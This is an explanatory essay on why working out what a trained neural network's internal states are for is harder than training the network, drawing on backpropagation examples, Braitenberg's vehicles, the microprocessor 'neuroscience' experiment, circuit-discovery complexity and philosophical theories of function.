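# Why it is harder to infer what a trained network's internal states are for than to train the network

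## Training a network without designing its parts

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that no programmer chose. A training procedure finds those numbers by making small corrections to them until the program's outputs are good enough, and the people who run the procedure need not know what any particular number does. Working out what the numbers do has proved harder than training the network. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg stated this asymmetry as a general law in 1984. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the problem, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

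### Weights and activations

The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron, which computes a single number. It multiplies each number arriving from earlier units by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. With inputs y₁, y₂ and so on, the total is

x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

and the unit's output is f(x). One common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Units sit in layers, each layer taking its inputs from earlier ones, and the units between input and output are "hidden" units. The non-linear step is there because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Without it, a hundred layers could do no more than one.

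*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made the standard training method widely known, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives a row of six binary digits and should turn its output on when the row is symmetric, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. Training produced a solution with two hidden units. One has incoming weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. For the row 100001, the weighted sum is 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, and the weights cancel in the same way for every other symmetric row. For asymmetric rows, the sum is always at least 3.4 away from zero, because the three sizes of weight are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetric row turns on one of the two units, which turns the output off.

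In this example, the weights are the same for every input row, but the hidden unit's value depends on the row. More generally, training determines a network's weights, which then stay fixed, while the network computes its activations anew for each input. A network's internal states are the activations between its input and output.

The interesting quantity is often a weighted combination of all the activations in a layer, which researchers call a direction, rather than one unit's activation. If the layer's activations are h₁, h₂, … and the direction is the list v₁, v₂, …, its value on a given input is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, and a single unit is the case where one v is 1 and the rest are 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the example of the activations that stand for a word, where singular versus plural might lie along one direction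 and male versus female along another, with neither matching any single unit.

Much of the research concerns transformer language models. These models take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model keeps a list of activations for each token in the text. Each layer adds to this list the outputs of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's list separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer *l* as hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ, with a for attention and f for feed-forward. This running total, h, is called the residual stream.

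### One training step

Training begins with random weights and then repeats one step a great many times. The network computes its output on some examples. A formula called the loss scores how bad the output was. The procedure then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a little the other way. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the rule is

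θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of those rates.

One simple network has an input, a hidden unit and an output, connected in a chain. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so the hidden unit has the value 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared difference, the loss is 0.5. Increasing the second weight would raise the loss at a rate of 1. Increasing the first would raise it at a rate of 6, because the input and the second weight both multiply any change to the first weight. A training step with a step size of 0.01 lowers each weight by 0.01 times its rate, giving 0.44 and 2.99. On the same input, the output is then about 2.63 and the loss falls to 0.20.

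Meanwhile, the hidden unit's value has moved from 1 to 0.88, although the calculation had no target for it. The loss formula contains only the output and the right answer, and the hidden value changed because changing it reduced the loss.

Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to compute the rate at which the error changes with each weight in one backward pass, starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule layer by layer. The same method works for networks of very different sizes. A language model may have billions or trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and it goes through the prediction task trillions of times. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss still measures only the output, and nobody supplies a desired value for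 anything between the input and the output.

Training can nonetheless produce internal states that look meaningful. Rumelhart and colleagues built a second network to store facts about two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", the network should switch on the output units for the people who fit. Each person had a separate input and output unit, so nothing in the data marked anyone as English or as a grandparent. They trained the network's 576 weights on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. After training, one of the six hidden units that receive the person's name distinguished the English from the Italians, another varied with the person's generation, and a third varied with the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right,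 which it could not have done just by memorizing the other 100.

It helped that the experimenters had drawn the family trees themselves, because they knew in advance the few properties that were likely to matter. Someone studying a model trained on a large part of the written record has no comparable list of properties to look for. Before training, the units in a layer differ only in their random starting weights, so there is no reason for nationality to be represented by one particular unit, or by a single unit at all.

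### Full access without names

A programmer who needs to track unread messages creates a variable with a name like unread_count, which gives later readers of the code a first clue to its purpose. Amodei (2025) writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas nobody can say in that much detail why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows co-founder Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

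Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program, whose source code has been translated into machine instructions without the variable names. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. A reader who does not know what x and y represent cannot tell what a line such as y = x + 5 is for. People who reverse-engineer compiled software have this problem. They must decide how to divide the memory into variables and then find out what each variable represents.

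Studying a trained network is like reverse engineering a compiled program, but the comparison understates the difficulty. The reverse engineer is usually trying to recover a source file that once existed, with names in it, whereas a trained network never had one. There may be a readable program that matches what the network does, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that one exists, or that there is only one.

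What makes the situation strange is how little is out of reach. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and that the equations governing training are known because people wrote them down. They are arguing about a theory of training rather than about the meaning of particular states, but their diagnosis applies to both: the obstacle is complexity, since very many quantities interact in non-linear ways, and not any shortage of data. An experimenter can also set an activation to any chosen value, or copy it from a run on one text into a run on another, and see what comes out. Quanta Magazine likens all this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation.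 (The access does depend on holding the weights. Barez and colleagues note that people who can only send queries to a deployed system often lack it.)

Full access to a network is sometimes enough to work out what its internal states are for. The 1986 symmetry network has fourteen weights, and anyone who reads them and does some arithmetic can explain everything it does. In large models, researchers have worked out the roles of some internal states, but not most.

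Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. They disagree about what the field includes. Barez and colleagues count only work that supports causal claims by intervening on a model's internals, while Rai and colleagues include any attempt to describe the internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical standard for success, under which someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

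### Present, used, and for what

Suppose a researcher finds a unit like the English–Italian one and asks what it means. That question combines at least three others, and evidence that answers one may not answer the rest.

One question is whether a piece of information is present in the state at all, which is a weak condition. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how several disciplines use the word "representation", describes a least restrictive sense in which any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires the mutual information between the state R and the property z to be above zero, written I(R, z) > 0, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the family network, almost any fact about the people would meet this condition. If the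 24 people produce 24 different patterns on the six hidden units, then a lookup table from patterns to people will recover any fact about them, including facts irrelevant to the network's task, such as whether their name has an even number of letters.

So a researcher also has to ask whether the network uses the information, meaning that later computation depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between all the information someone could decode from a state and the part that downstream computation does decode, and recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later states or behaviour change as expected. In the family network, a researcher could run the question about Colin's aunts, replace the activation of the English–Italian unit with the value it takes for Colin's Italian counterpart, and check whether the answer moves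 to the Italian aunts. Rumelhart and colleagues inferred the unit's role less directly, from its incoming weights. They had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, so a weight stayed large only if the error corrections kept building it up again. Large weights are therefore decent evidence that the connections helped to reduce the error, but they do not establish what information the later layers used from the unit.

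Even a successful swap would not settle what the state is for. Nobody in the English family has a relative in the Italian one, so "the person in the question is English" and "the answer is someone English" are true in exactly the same cases. A unit that served to track either one would behave identically on all 104 facts. The experimenters described the unit as distinguishing between people, which is natural because its input comes from people's names. Someone who started from the output might have described it as ruling out half the answers.

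Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with animals. In *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) consider the many species that flee from a dark shape growing larger in their field of view. Activity in the animal's brain may closely match the looming shape and may cause the escape, yet it is usually taken to represent something dangerous, and a looming patch of darkness is not dangerous in itself. Correlation and causation are consistent with both descriptions, so Baker and colleagues also require a purpose, which determines what counts as misrepresentation. When an animal flees from a harmless shadow, the state is wrong if it is for detecting danger but correct if it is for detecting looming shapes. Penn Today's *Defining neural representation*, which describes the later published version of the work, gives survival as the purpose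 when a mouse runs from a predator. Survival cannot supply a purpose for a network's states, but the network's training history and loss might, depending on which theory of function one accepts.

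## Why analysing a mechanism is harder than inventing one

Valentino Braitenberg spent years counting nerve fibres in flies and synapses in mice before he published *Vehicles* in 1984. The book is a series of thought experiments about small imaginary carts, each with sensors at the front, motors at the back and wires in between. He describes each cart's wiring, then imagines what people would make of its movements if they had never seen the wires. His law about analysis and invention comes from comparing the actual wiring with what those people would suppose.

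### Two sensors, two motors

Vehicles 2 and 3 have a sensor and a motor on each side. Suppose the sensors respond to light and a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle, a little to the left. The left sensor is nearer the lamp, so it responds more strongly. The vehicle's movement then depends on whether each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side or the opposite side, and on whether a signal speeds the motor up or slows it down.

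In vehicle 2a, the wires stay on their own side and signals speed the motors up, so the left motor runs faster and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. In vehicle 2b, the wires cross, so the right motor runs faster and the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. In vehicle 3, the motors run by themselves and light slows them down, which reverses the turns and makes the cart linger near the lamp.

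| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light on a motor | Path near a lamp | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | same side | speeds it up | turns away, then slows down in the dark | a coward |
| 2b | crossed | speeds it up | turns towards the lamp and hits it fast | aggressive |
| 3a | same side | slows it down | turns towards the lamp and stops, facing it | loves the lamp |
| 3b | crossed | slows it down | stays nearby for a while, then turns away and speeds off | an explorer |

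Braitenberg expected observers to find it hard to avoid psychological words when describing his vehicles. He imagines them saying that a vehicle with four pairs of sensors, for things like heat and oxygen as well as light, has values and knowledge. The builder knows that vehicle 2a seems cowardly because two uncrossed wires connect its sensors to its motors.

Braitenberg called his conclusion the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Shalizi's 1997 review of Braitenberg's book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, explains that designing a mechanism to do something is easier than working out how nature does it. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson quote Braitenberg's reason in *From Bricks to Brains* (2010). An inventor starts from known parts and deduces what they will do, which is "a straightforward path", while an analyst starts from what the machine does and has to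 search for parts that would explain it. Braitenberg added that "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity."

He argues that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, that an outside observer sees only the behaviour, and that the observer is likely to choose an overly complicated mechanism from those that fit. An analyst has to find the mechanism that is actually there, which is harder than inventing any mechanism that works.

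### How much behaviour can settle

Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A cart with a camera and a computer that calculated the lamp's bearing could follow the same path as vehicle 2b. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a precise version of this idea for sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from its current state to the next by a fixed rule, and the experimenter can record the machine's outputs. Moore showed that after any finite experiment on such a machine, even one that uses several copies of it, there are other machines that would have produced the same outputs. Some further experiment would distinguish each of these machines from the original.

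A sealed machine has one button and a display that shows 0 or 1. Someone presses the button a thousand times and sees 0 every time. The machine may have a single state and always show 0. Or it may have 1,001 states, count the presses, and show 1 on the next one. Seeing 0 on more presses would rule out that counter, but not one with even more states.

*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that the proof works in the same way. Any rule that fits a finite record could be the whole rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Observation can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Scientists can still build and test models, as Fields stresses, but they can't infer from the record that a model is complete.

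The situation changes if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose the machine with one button is known to have at most 1,000. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself, so in a thousand presses it must have passed through every state it can reach. All of them showed 0, so it will always show 0. More generally, if two machines have at most *n* states each and behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. An experimenter who can reset the machine can try every sequence of that length and will then know how the machine responds to any sequence.

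For a machine with two buttons and *n* states, there are 2^(2*n*−1) sequences to try, which is about half a million for ten states and 550 billion for twenty. Many machines can be tested more quickly, but not a combination lock, which opens on one sequence and reacts the same way to all the others. In the worst case, a person with no other clue has to try nearly every sequence.

Even a complete record of a machine's behaviour is not enough to identify its mechanism. A machine with ten states that all output 0 behaves exactly like a machine with one such state. An analyst who sees only the behaviour can recover the smallest machine that would produce it, but the actual machine may be different.

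### Whether observers overestimate complexity

Moore's theorem does not imply Braitenberg's premise that people overestimate a mechanism's complexity. That premise is a psychological claim and needs separate evidence. Dawson and colleagues offer the example of the female cricket, which finds a mate by walking towards a male's song and does this badly if the song has the wrong rhythm. Researchers generally inferred that she has one mechanism for recognising the song and another for locating it.

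Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot to test a simpler model, a circuit of four artificial neurons. Each of two auditory neurons excited the motor neuron on its own side and inhibited the one on the other side, so the robot turned towards whichever ear responded first. Although they had built it only to locate sounds, the robot tracked songs less well when the interval between syllables changed, wandered about when the song came from overhead, and picked out one song when several were playing. Biologists had usually taken such behaviour as evidence that crickets analyse songs, but in the robot it resulted from the distance between the ears and the delays in the neurons. Webb and her co-author Scutt concluded only that much of the evidence for the two-part theory could not rule out their simpler model, not that crickets work like the robot.

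Dawson and colleagues think that observers make this mistake because they look for all the complexity inside the machine and forget its surroundings. They attached a pen to a Lego version of vehicle 2, and it drew a tangled line. Anyone trying to reproduce the line from the drawing alone would probably write a long program of turns and pen movements. The line was tangled because the robot was following a lamp that someone was moving along a tangled path.

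These are good examples, but two are not enough to establish a general rule about human judgement, and the chip experiment described below produced mistakes in the opposite direction. The rest of Braitenberg's argument doesn't depend on this premise, because even an unbiased observer would have to search among many candidates. Shalizi finds some encouragement in Braitenberg's law. If design is so much easier than analysis, perhaps nature's mechanisms only look hopelessly complicated to people trying to analyse them.

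### Opening the box

Anyone who has a trained network's file can inspect the network's internals. Braitenberg's premise that observers see only behaviour is therefore false for trained networks, and Moore's theorem about unknown machines does not apply to them. The difficulty of analysing them must have another cause.

*Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of notes for a 2001 robotics course at Brown University, points out that a person who has the program or the wiring diagram can still find it hard to explain how it produces the behaviour. Engineers know this problem from experience, since it is what makes debugging difficult.

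*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) summarises the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, which compares how engineers and biologists would study a radio. An engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram. Lazebnik's biologists get a hundred radios, cut one transistor out of each, and report a statistically significant buzz in the damaged radios. They also grind up a resistor and find that its composition correlates with volume. Their final diagram has arrows from the antenna to the circuit board and from the circuit board to the speaker, but nobody could use it to build a radio.

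Brown also imagines neuroscientists coming across a computer. One measures voltages across the motherboard. Others photograph the heat it gives off during different tasks. A neurophysiologist lowers an electrode into the processor, finds spots that respond to certain numbers, and calls the region a number area. A neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammers and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. All their measurements are accurate, but none of the researchers learns how the computer works. For Brown, learning that means being able to reproduce the computer's function.

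### An experiment on a whole chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real experiment, whereas Lazebnik and Brown could choose how their stories came out. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had stripped the casing from the chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The reconstruction was accurate enough that a simulation of it could run the original games, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

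A chip is a useful test case because engineers already know how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction then switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers (small stores for numbers) and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods of neuroscience would produce a similar description.

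They began with damage. For each transistor, they ran the simulation with that transistor stuck in the "on" position and checked whether the game got as far as drawing its first frame. In 1,565 cases the damage made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than there are transistors, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

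Each transistor does a tiny part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers. Nothing in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, since the game is a program on a cartridge. Someone who knew nothing about chips might still conclude that a few dozen of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors, which Jonas and Kording call grossly misleading. A transistor can pass the test for a Donkey Kong transistor simply because that game's opening instructions need it and those of the other two games don't. If a fourth game also needed it, it would no longer pass. The test shows that the transistor is necessary for one of these three programs to start, but not what the transistor is for.

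The experiments were also unusually clean, because Jonas and Kording could disable one part at a time and the chip, unlike a brain, cannot reorganise itself after damage. They thought the results would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because a failure could then be linked to that operation rather than to a whole game.

Neuroscientists often plot how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording next did the same for individual transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotting each transistor's rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five was directly involved in setting the brightness. They guess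 that brightness and transistor activity both varied between different stages of the game.

Statistics on larger groups of transistors had similar defects:

- An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of the types made sense, such as the transistors that hold a stored value. But all the transistors on the chip are physically of one type.
- Pairs of transistors, from a sample of 64, had only weak correlations. Treating the transistors as independent nevertheless gave badly wrong predictions of how often many would switch together.
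- Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation and had no role in it.

A method called Granger causality did better. It tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal beyond what the second signal's own past can predict. With it, Jonas and Kording correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic) and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But they also wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

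Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are important to how the chip works, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already had the list of 25. Knowing that a processor has a clock also explains little about how it adds.

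The study is strong evidence that complete data and standard methods are not enough. It also counts against treating Brown's standard as sufficient, because the simulation reproduced the chip's function transistor by transistor and whoever ran it still had to explain how the chip worked. Similarly, anyone with a trained network's file can copy the network perfectly and still have to explain how it works. The study is not evidence that nobody could have worked out the chip from the inside. Jonas and Kording say that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They blame the methods their field was using, not the amount of data or the people.

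The mistakes are also evidence against Braitenberg's claim that people overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it. "This transistor is for Donkey Kong" and "this one is for brightness" are much simpler than the truth. People may imagine too much machinery when they watch behaviour in a complicated environment, but measuring one part at a time leads them to assign that part too simple a function.

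### Engineered levels and learned ones

A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog essay updated in 2026, argues that the question in its title has a different answer for chips because engineers designed them in separate levels. Transistor designers and video game programmers do not think about each other's work. A fixed interface hides each level's workings from the next, so either level can change without disturbing the other. It would be surprising if the state of a single transistor had much to do with what was on the screen.

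Learning does not produce that separation, according to the essay. A brain or a network can improve only through many small changes to its connections, each of which has to leave the whole system working. In a network, backpropagation (the backward pass described earlier) adjusts the inner parts according to their effect on the final result. The author thinks this ties internal states more closely to things in the outside world. That would explain why neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular actress, and why researchers can find interpretable units in language models and steer the models by changing them.

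If this is right, the failure of these methods on a chip is weak evidence that they will fail on a network. The small network trained on family relationships supports this, because one of its hidden units did distinguish the English from the Italians. No transistor in the 6502 has a comparable role in Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also warned against generalising too freely from processors to brains, because the two come about so differently.

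However, the separation of levels also makes a chip easy to explain to a student. An engineer can describe a register without mentioning transistors because its designers made sure that the details underneath wouldn't matter. If training doesn't create levels like these, a network may be easier than a chip to correlate with the world but harder to explain completely. The essay similarly concludes that researchers can find internal variables that track things and can sometimes use them to steer behaviour, but cannot yet explain a language model the way one can explain how a key starts an engine.

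Researchers also can't check their interpretation of a language model's internal states against a known design. In the microprocessor, some transistors' activity tracked pixel brightness, but engineers could rule that out as their function because they already knew what the transistors did. Steering, which changes the internal state, gives better evidence than tracking, but a similar test can still mislead. Disabling certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong from running but not the other games, even though those transistors had no function specific to Donkey Kong.

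### Harmless differences and real ones

Opening the box brings in a complication that outside observers don't have. The weights contain details that make no difference to anything the network does. Take a network with one input, three hidden units and one output, which computes

y = c + v₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂) + v₃ tanh(w₃x + b₃)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The order of the three terms does not affect their sum, so the units can trade places, along with their weights, in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. And because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's w, b and v leaves its contribution unchanged. Each unit offers that choice independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Altogether there are 6 × 8 = 48 arrangements of the weights that compute the same function for every x. With ten hidden units there are about 3.7 billion.

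The sign change does not work for units that replace negative totals with zero. However, doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true for any other positive factor, so there are infinitely many equivalent settings.

Someone who understands one of the 48 arrangements can convert the explanation to any of the others by renumbering the units and swapping "high" and "low", so this is not a serious obstacle to interpretation. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for networks of this kind with no redundant units, no other changes to the weights preserve the function. Complete knowledge of such a network's behaviour therefore determines its mechanism, apart from the labels. The conditions are demanding, because the analyst must know the output for every possible input and that no unit is redundant.

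Outside those conditions, two networks can give the same answers by different algorithms. In the 1986 symmetry network, each of the two hidden units depends on the whole row. Another network could do the same task with six hidden units, two for each mirrored pair of digits. For each pair, one unit would turn on when the left digit was 1 and the right digit 0, and the other when they were reversed. The output would switch off if any of the six units came on. The two networks would give the same output for all 64 possible rows.

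Renumbering the hidden units cannot turn one of these networks into the other, and holding a unit off shows how they differ. In the 1986 network, holding one hidden unit off makes the network misclassify 28 of the 56 asymmetric rows as symmetric. These are the rows whose weighted sum has the sign that unit responds to. In the other network, holding one unit off causes mistakes on only 4 rows, those in which that unit's pair is the only mismatch and differs in the direction the unit detects. A description of what the hidden units do in one network would therefore be false of the other, even though a user could never tell which was running.

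### The cost of searching for a circuit

Analysing a network often means finding a circuit, a subset of its components that accounts for some behaviour. Even when every component is visible, a computer cannot test every subset of a large network. A network with 20 components has about a million subsets, and one with 300 has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. The question is whether a faster method always works.

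In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to answer a long list of precise questions about plain layered networks. They proved that many of these questions are NP-hard, including whether a given network contains a circuit of at most a certain size that, on its own, gives the same output as the full network on a given input. A method that answered any of the NP-hard questions quickly in every case could therefore be used to solve many other problems quickly, such as difficult scheduling problems and logic puzzles, for which no fast method is known. Many of the questions remain hard when particular features of the network or the circuit are small, and many are hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

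They also proved that some more modest questions are easy. For example, an analyst can remove units one at a time, checking the output after each removal, and put back the first unit whose loss changes it. The remaining circuit gives the right output and contains at least one unit it can't do without. This takes at most one check per unit, but the circuit may be much larger than necessary, and most of its units may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

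NP-hardness describes the worst case. Proofs of it typically work by turning any logic puzzle into a network that has a small circuit only if the puzzle has a solution, and training may never produce networks like that. Worst-case hardness also can't explain by itself why analysis is harder than training, because training is hard in the same sense. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a three-unit network can fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. People still train much larger networks every day, because the examples they care about are not the worst ones and they don't need a perfect fit. Searching for circuits might be just as manageable in practice.

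Finding the circuit would also be only part of the job. Jonas and Kording had all the wiring of their chip and still needed to know what the parts were for. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that before starting a search, researchers have to choose what to count as the smallest parts, and they assume that each part performs exactly one operation. Methods that work on large language models also tend to look for an algorithm specified beforehand, so, as with the adder, they are unlikely to find one that nobody thought of. Different ways of running the search can also lead to different circuits for the same behaviour.

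### Whether the comparison is fair

One could object that this compares two different jobs. Training succeeds if the score, which a computer can check, gets low enough. An enormous number of weight settings will do, including all 48 arrangements of a small network. Analysis has to produce a description that is true of one particular network and that a person can understand. On this objection, these differences make the second job harder, and the difficulty has nothing to do with mechanisms as such.

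The objection is largely correct, because much of the gap comes from requiring analysis, but not training, to produce something a person can understand. If analysis only had to predict the network's outputs, researchers could train a second network to imitate the first. That is no harder in principle than other training, but it leaves the analyst with another set of numbers to interpret. Training becomes harder if it has to produce a network that people can read, and researchers have managed this mainly for small networks with special designs.

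That requirement is fair, though, because someone who asks what an internal state does wants a description that a person can understand. Braitenberg's inventor and analyst show that analysis is still harder when both tasks must meet the same standard. Both end up with a wiring diagram they understand, but the inventor had it from the start. Dawson and colleagues trace the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people can truly understand only what they have made themselves.

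Trained networks don't fit Vico's principle or Braitenberg's picture of the inventor. Braitenberg could say of his vehicles that they contain nothing "that we have not put in ourselves". But the people who train a network make it without the explanation that Braitenberg's inventor starts with, so they have to analyse it like everyone else.

Training scales to larger networks far better than analysis does, even though the tiny symmetry network takes less effort to work out by hand than it took to train. The computation in a backward pass is roughly proportional to the size of the network. Analysis has no equivalent, because nobody has a formula that scores how close a description is to the truth and also shows how to improve it. Researchers do have partial scores, such as how well a state predicts some property of the input. But on the 6502, such a score would have been high even for transistors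 that were tuned to brightness without directly helping to produce it.

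## What it means for an internal state to have a function

Nobody assigned functions to the units of a trained network the way designers assigned them to the parts of the 6502 microprocessor. If one of the network's states has a function, facts other than a designer's intentions must give it that function. Philosophers of biology have debated what such facts could be since the 1970s, because nobody designed hearts or kidneys either.

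Their debate uses a distinction that interpretability researchers often blur. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside a model and for the property of the input that the component stands for. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. For example, a direction in a layer's activations might be a vehicle whose content is "this text is in French". An experimenter can measure the vehicle directly, but many philosophers think that its content depends on its function.

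### Three accounts of function

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. The analyst chooses the activity and works out what each part adds to it. A heart contributes to circulation by pumping. Its thumping adds nothing to circulation but helps doctors make diagnoses, so someone studying diagnosis could give the heart a different function. On this causal-role account, an activation is for something if it makes a definite contribution to a behaviour the analyst has chosen. It doesn't matter how the weights got their values, so a network that had the same weights by luck would have the same functions as the trained one.

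The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this account has difficulty with malfunction. If a part's function is something it is actually able to do, then a part that can't do it doesn't have that function. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin would not be malfunctioning, because secreting melatonin would not be its function. Some defenders of the account reply that a malfunctioning part is just a statistically unusual one, and others that biology can manage without the idea of malfunction.

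Larry Wright (1973) defined function in terms of history. The function of X is Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but that is hardly its function. Ruth Millikan (1984) and others therefore defined a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured traits of its type. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped. A damaged heart still belongs to a type with that history, so its function is to pump even though it fails to. On this selected-effect account, an activation's function is whatever effect led training to produce and keep states of its type.

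Neither account involves information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, though nobody thinks that is their function. Fred Dretske combined information with function. In his terms, one state indicates another if the second is certain given the first, under suitable background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would no longer do so if squirrels also rang doorbells. A state can't indicate something false, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Dretske suggested that a state represents a condition if learning gave it a role in causing movement because it indicated that condition.

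Requiring certainty is too strict for a network, which makes mistakes throughout training. Nicholas Shea proposes a weaker requirement in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, internal states represent things when they stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes that serve a task. A stabilising process, such as natural selection or learning, must have reinforced that task. An activation would then represent snow if it correlates with snow and that correlation helps explain how the network does what it learned to do.

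### Whether training counts as selection

Natural selection requires a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of copies. Training usually adjusts a single network and copies nothing. This is a reason to doubt that training can give the network's internal states selected effects.

The arithmetic of training suggests otherwise. In the earlier chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, the correction to the weight leading into the hidden unit was proportional to the weight leading out of it, which determines the unit's effect on the output. Training therefore changes what a unit responds to in proportion to that effect, which is close to a literal case of Wright's "X is there because it does Z".

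Selection may not require copying either. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that it should include cases in which some things persist and others don't, even if nothing reproduces. The steady shrinking of weights in the family-tree network fits this description well. Without shrinkage, a weight can survive from its random starting value even if it has never helped. On a selected-effect account, such a weight has no function, even if it happens to do something useful on a later input.

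Activations last for only one run, so training can't preserve individual ones. It preserves weights that produce a certain type of state on certain inputs. The function belongs to that type of state, much as pumping blood is the function of heartbeats in general.

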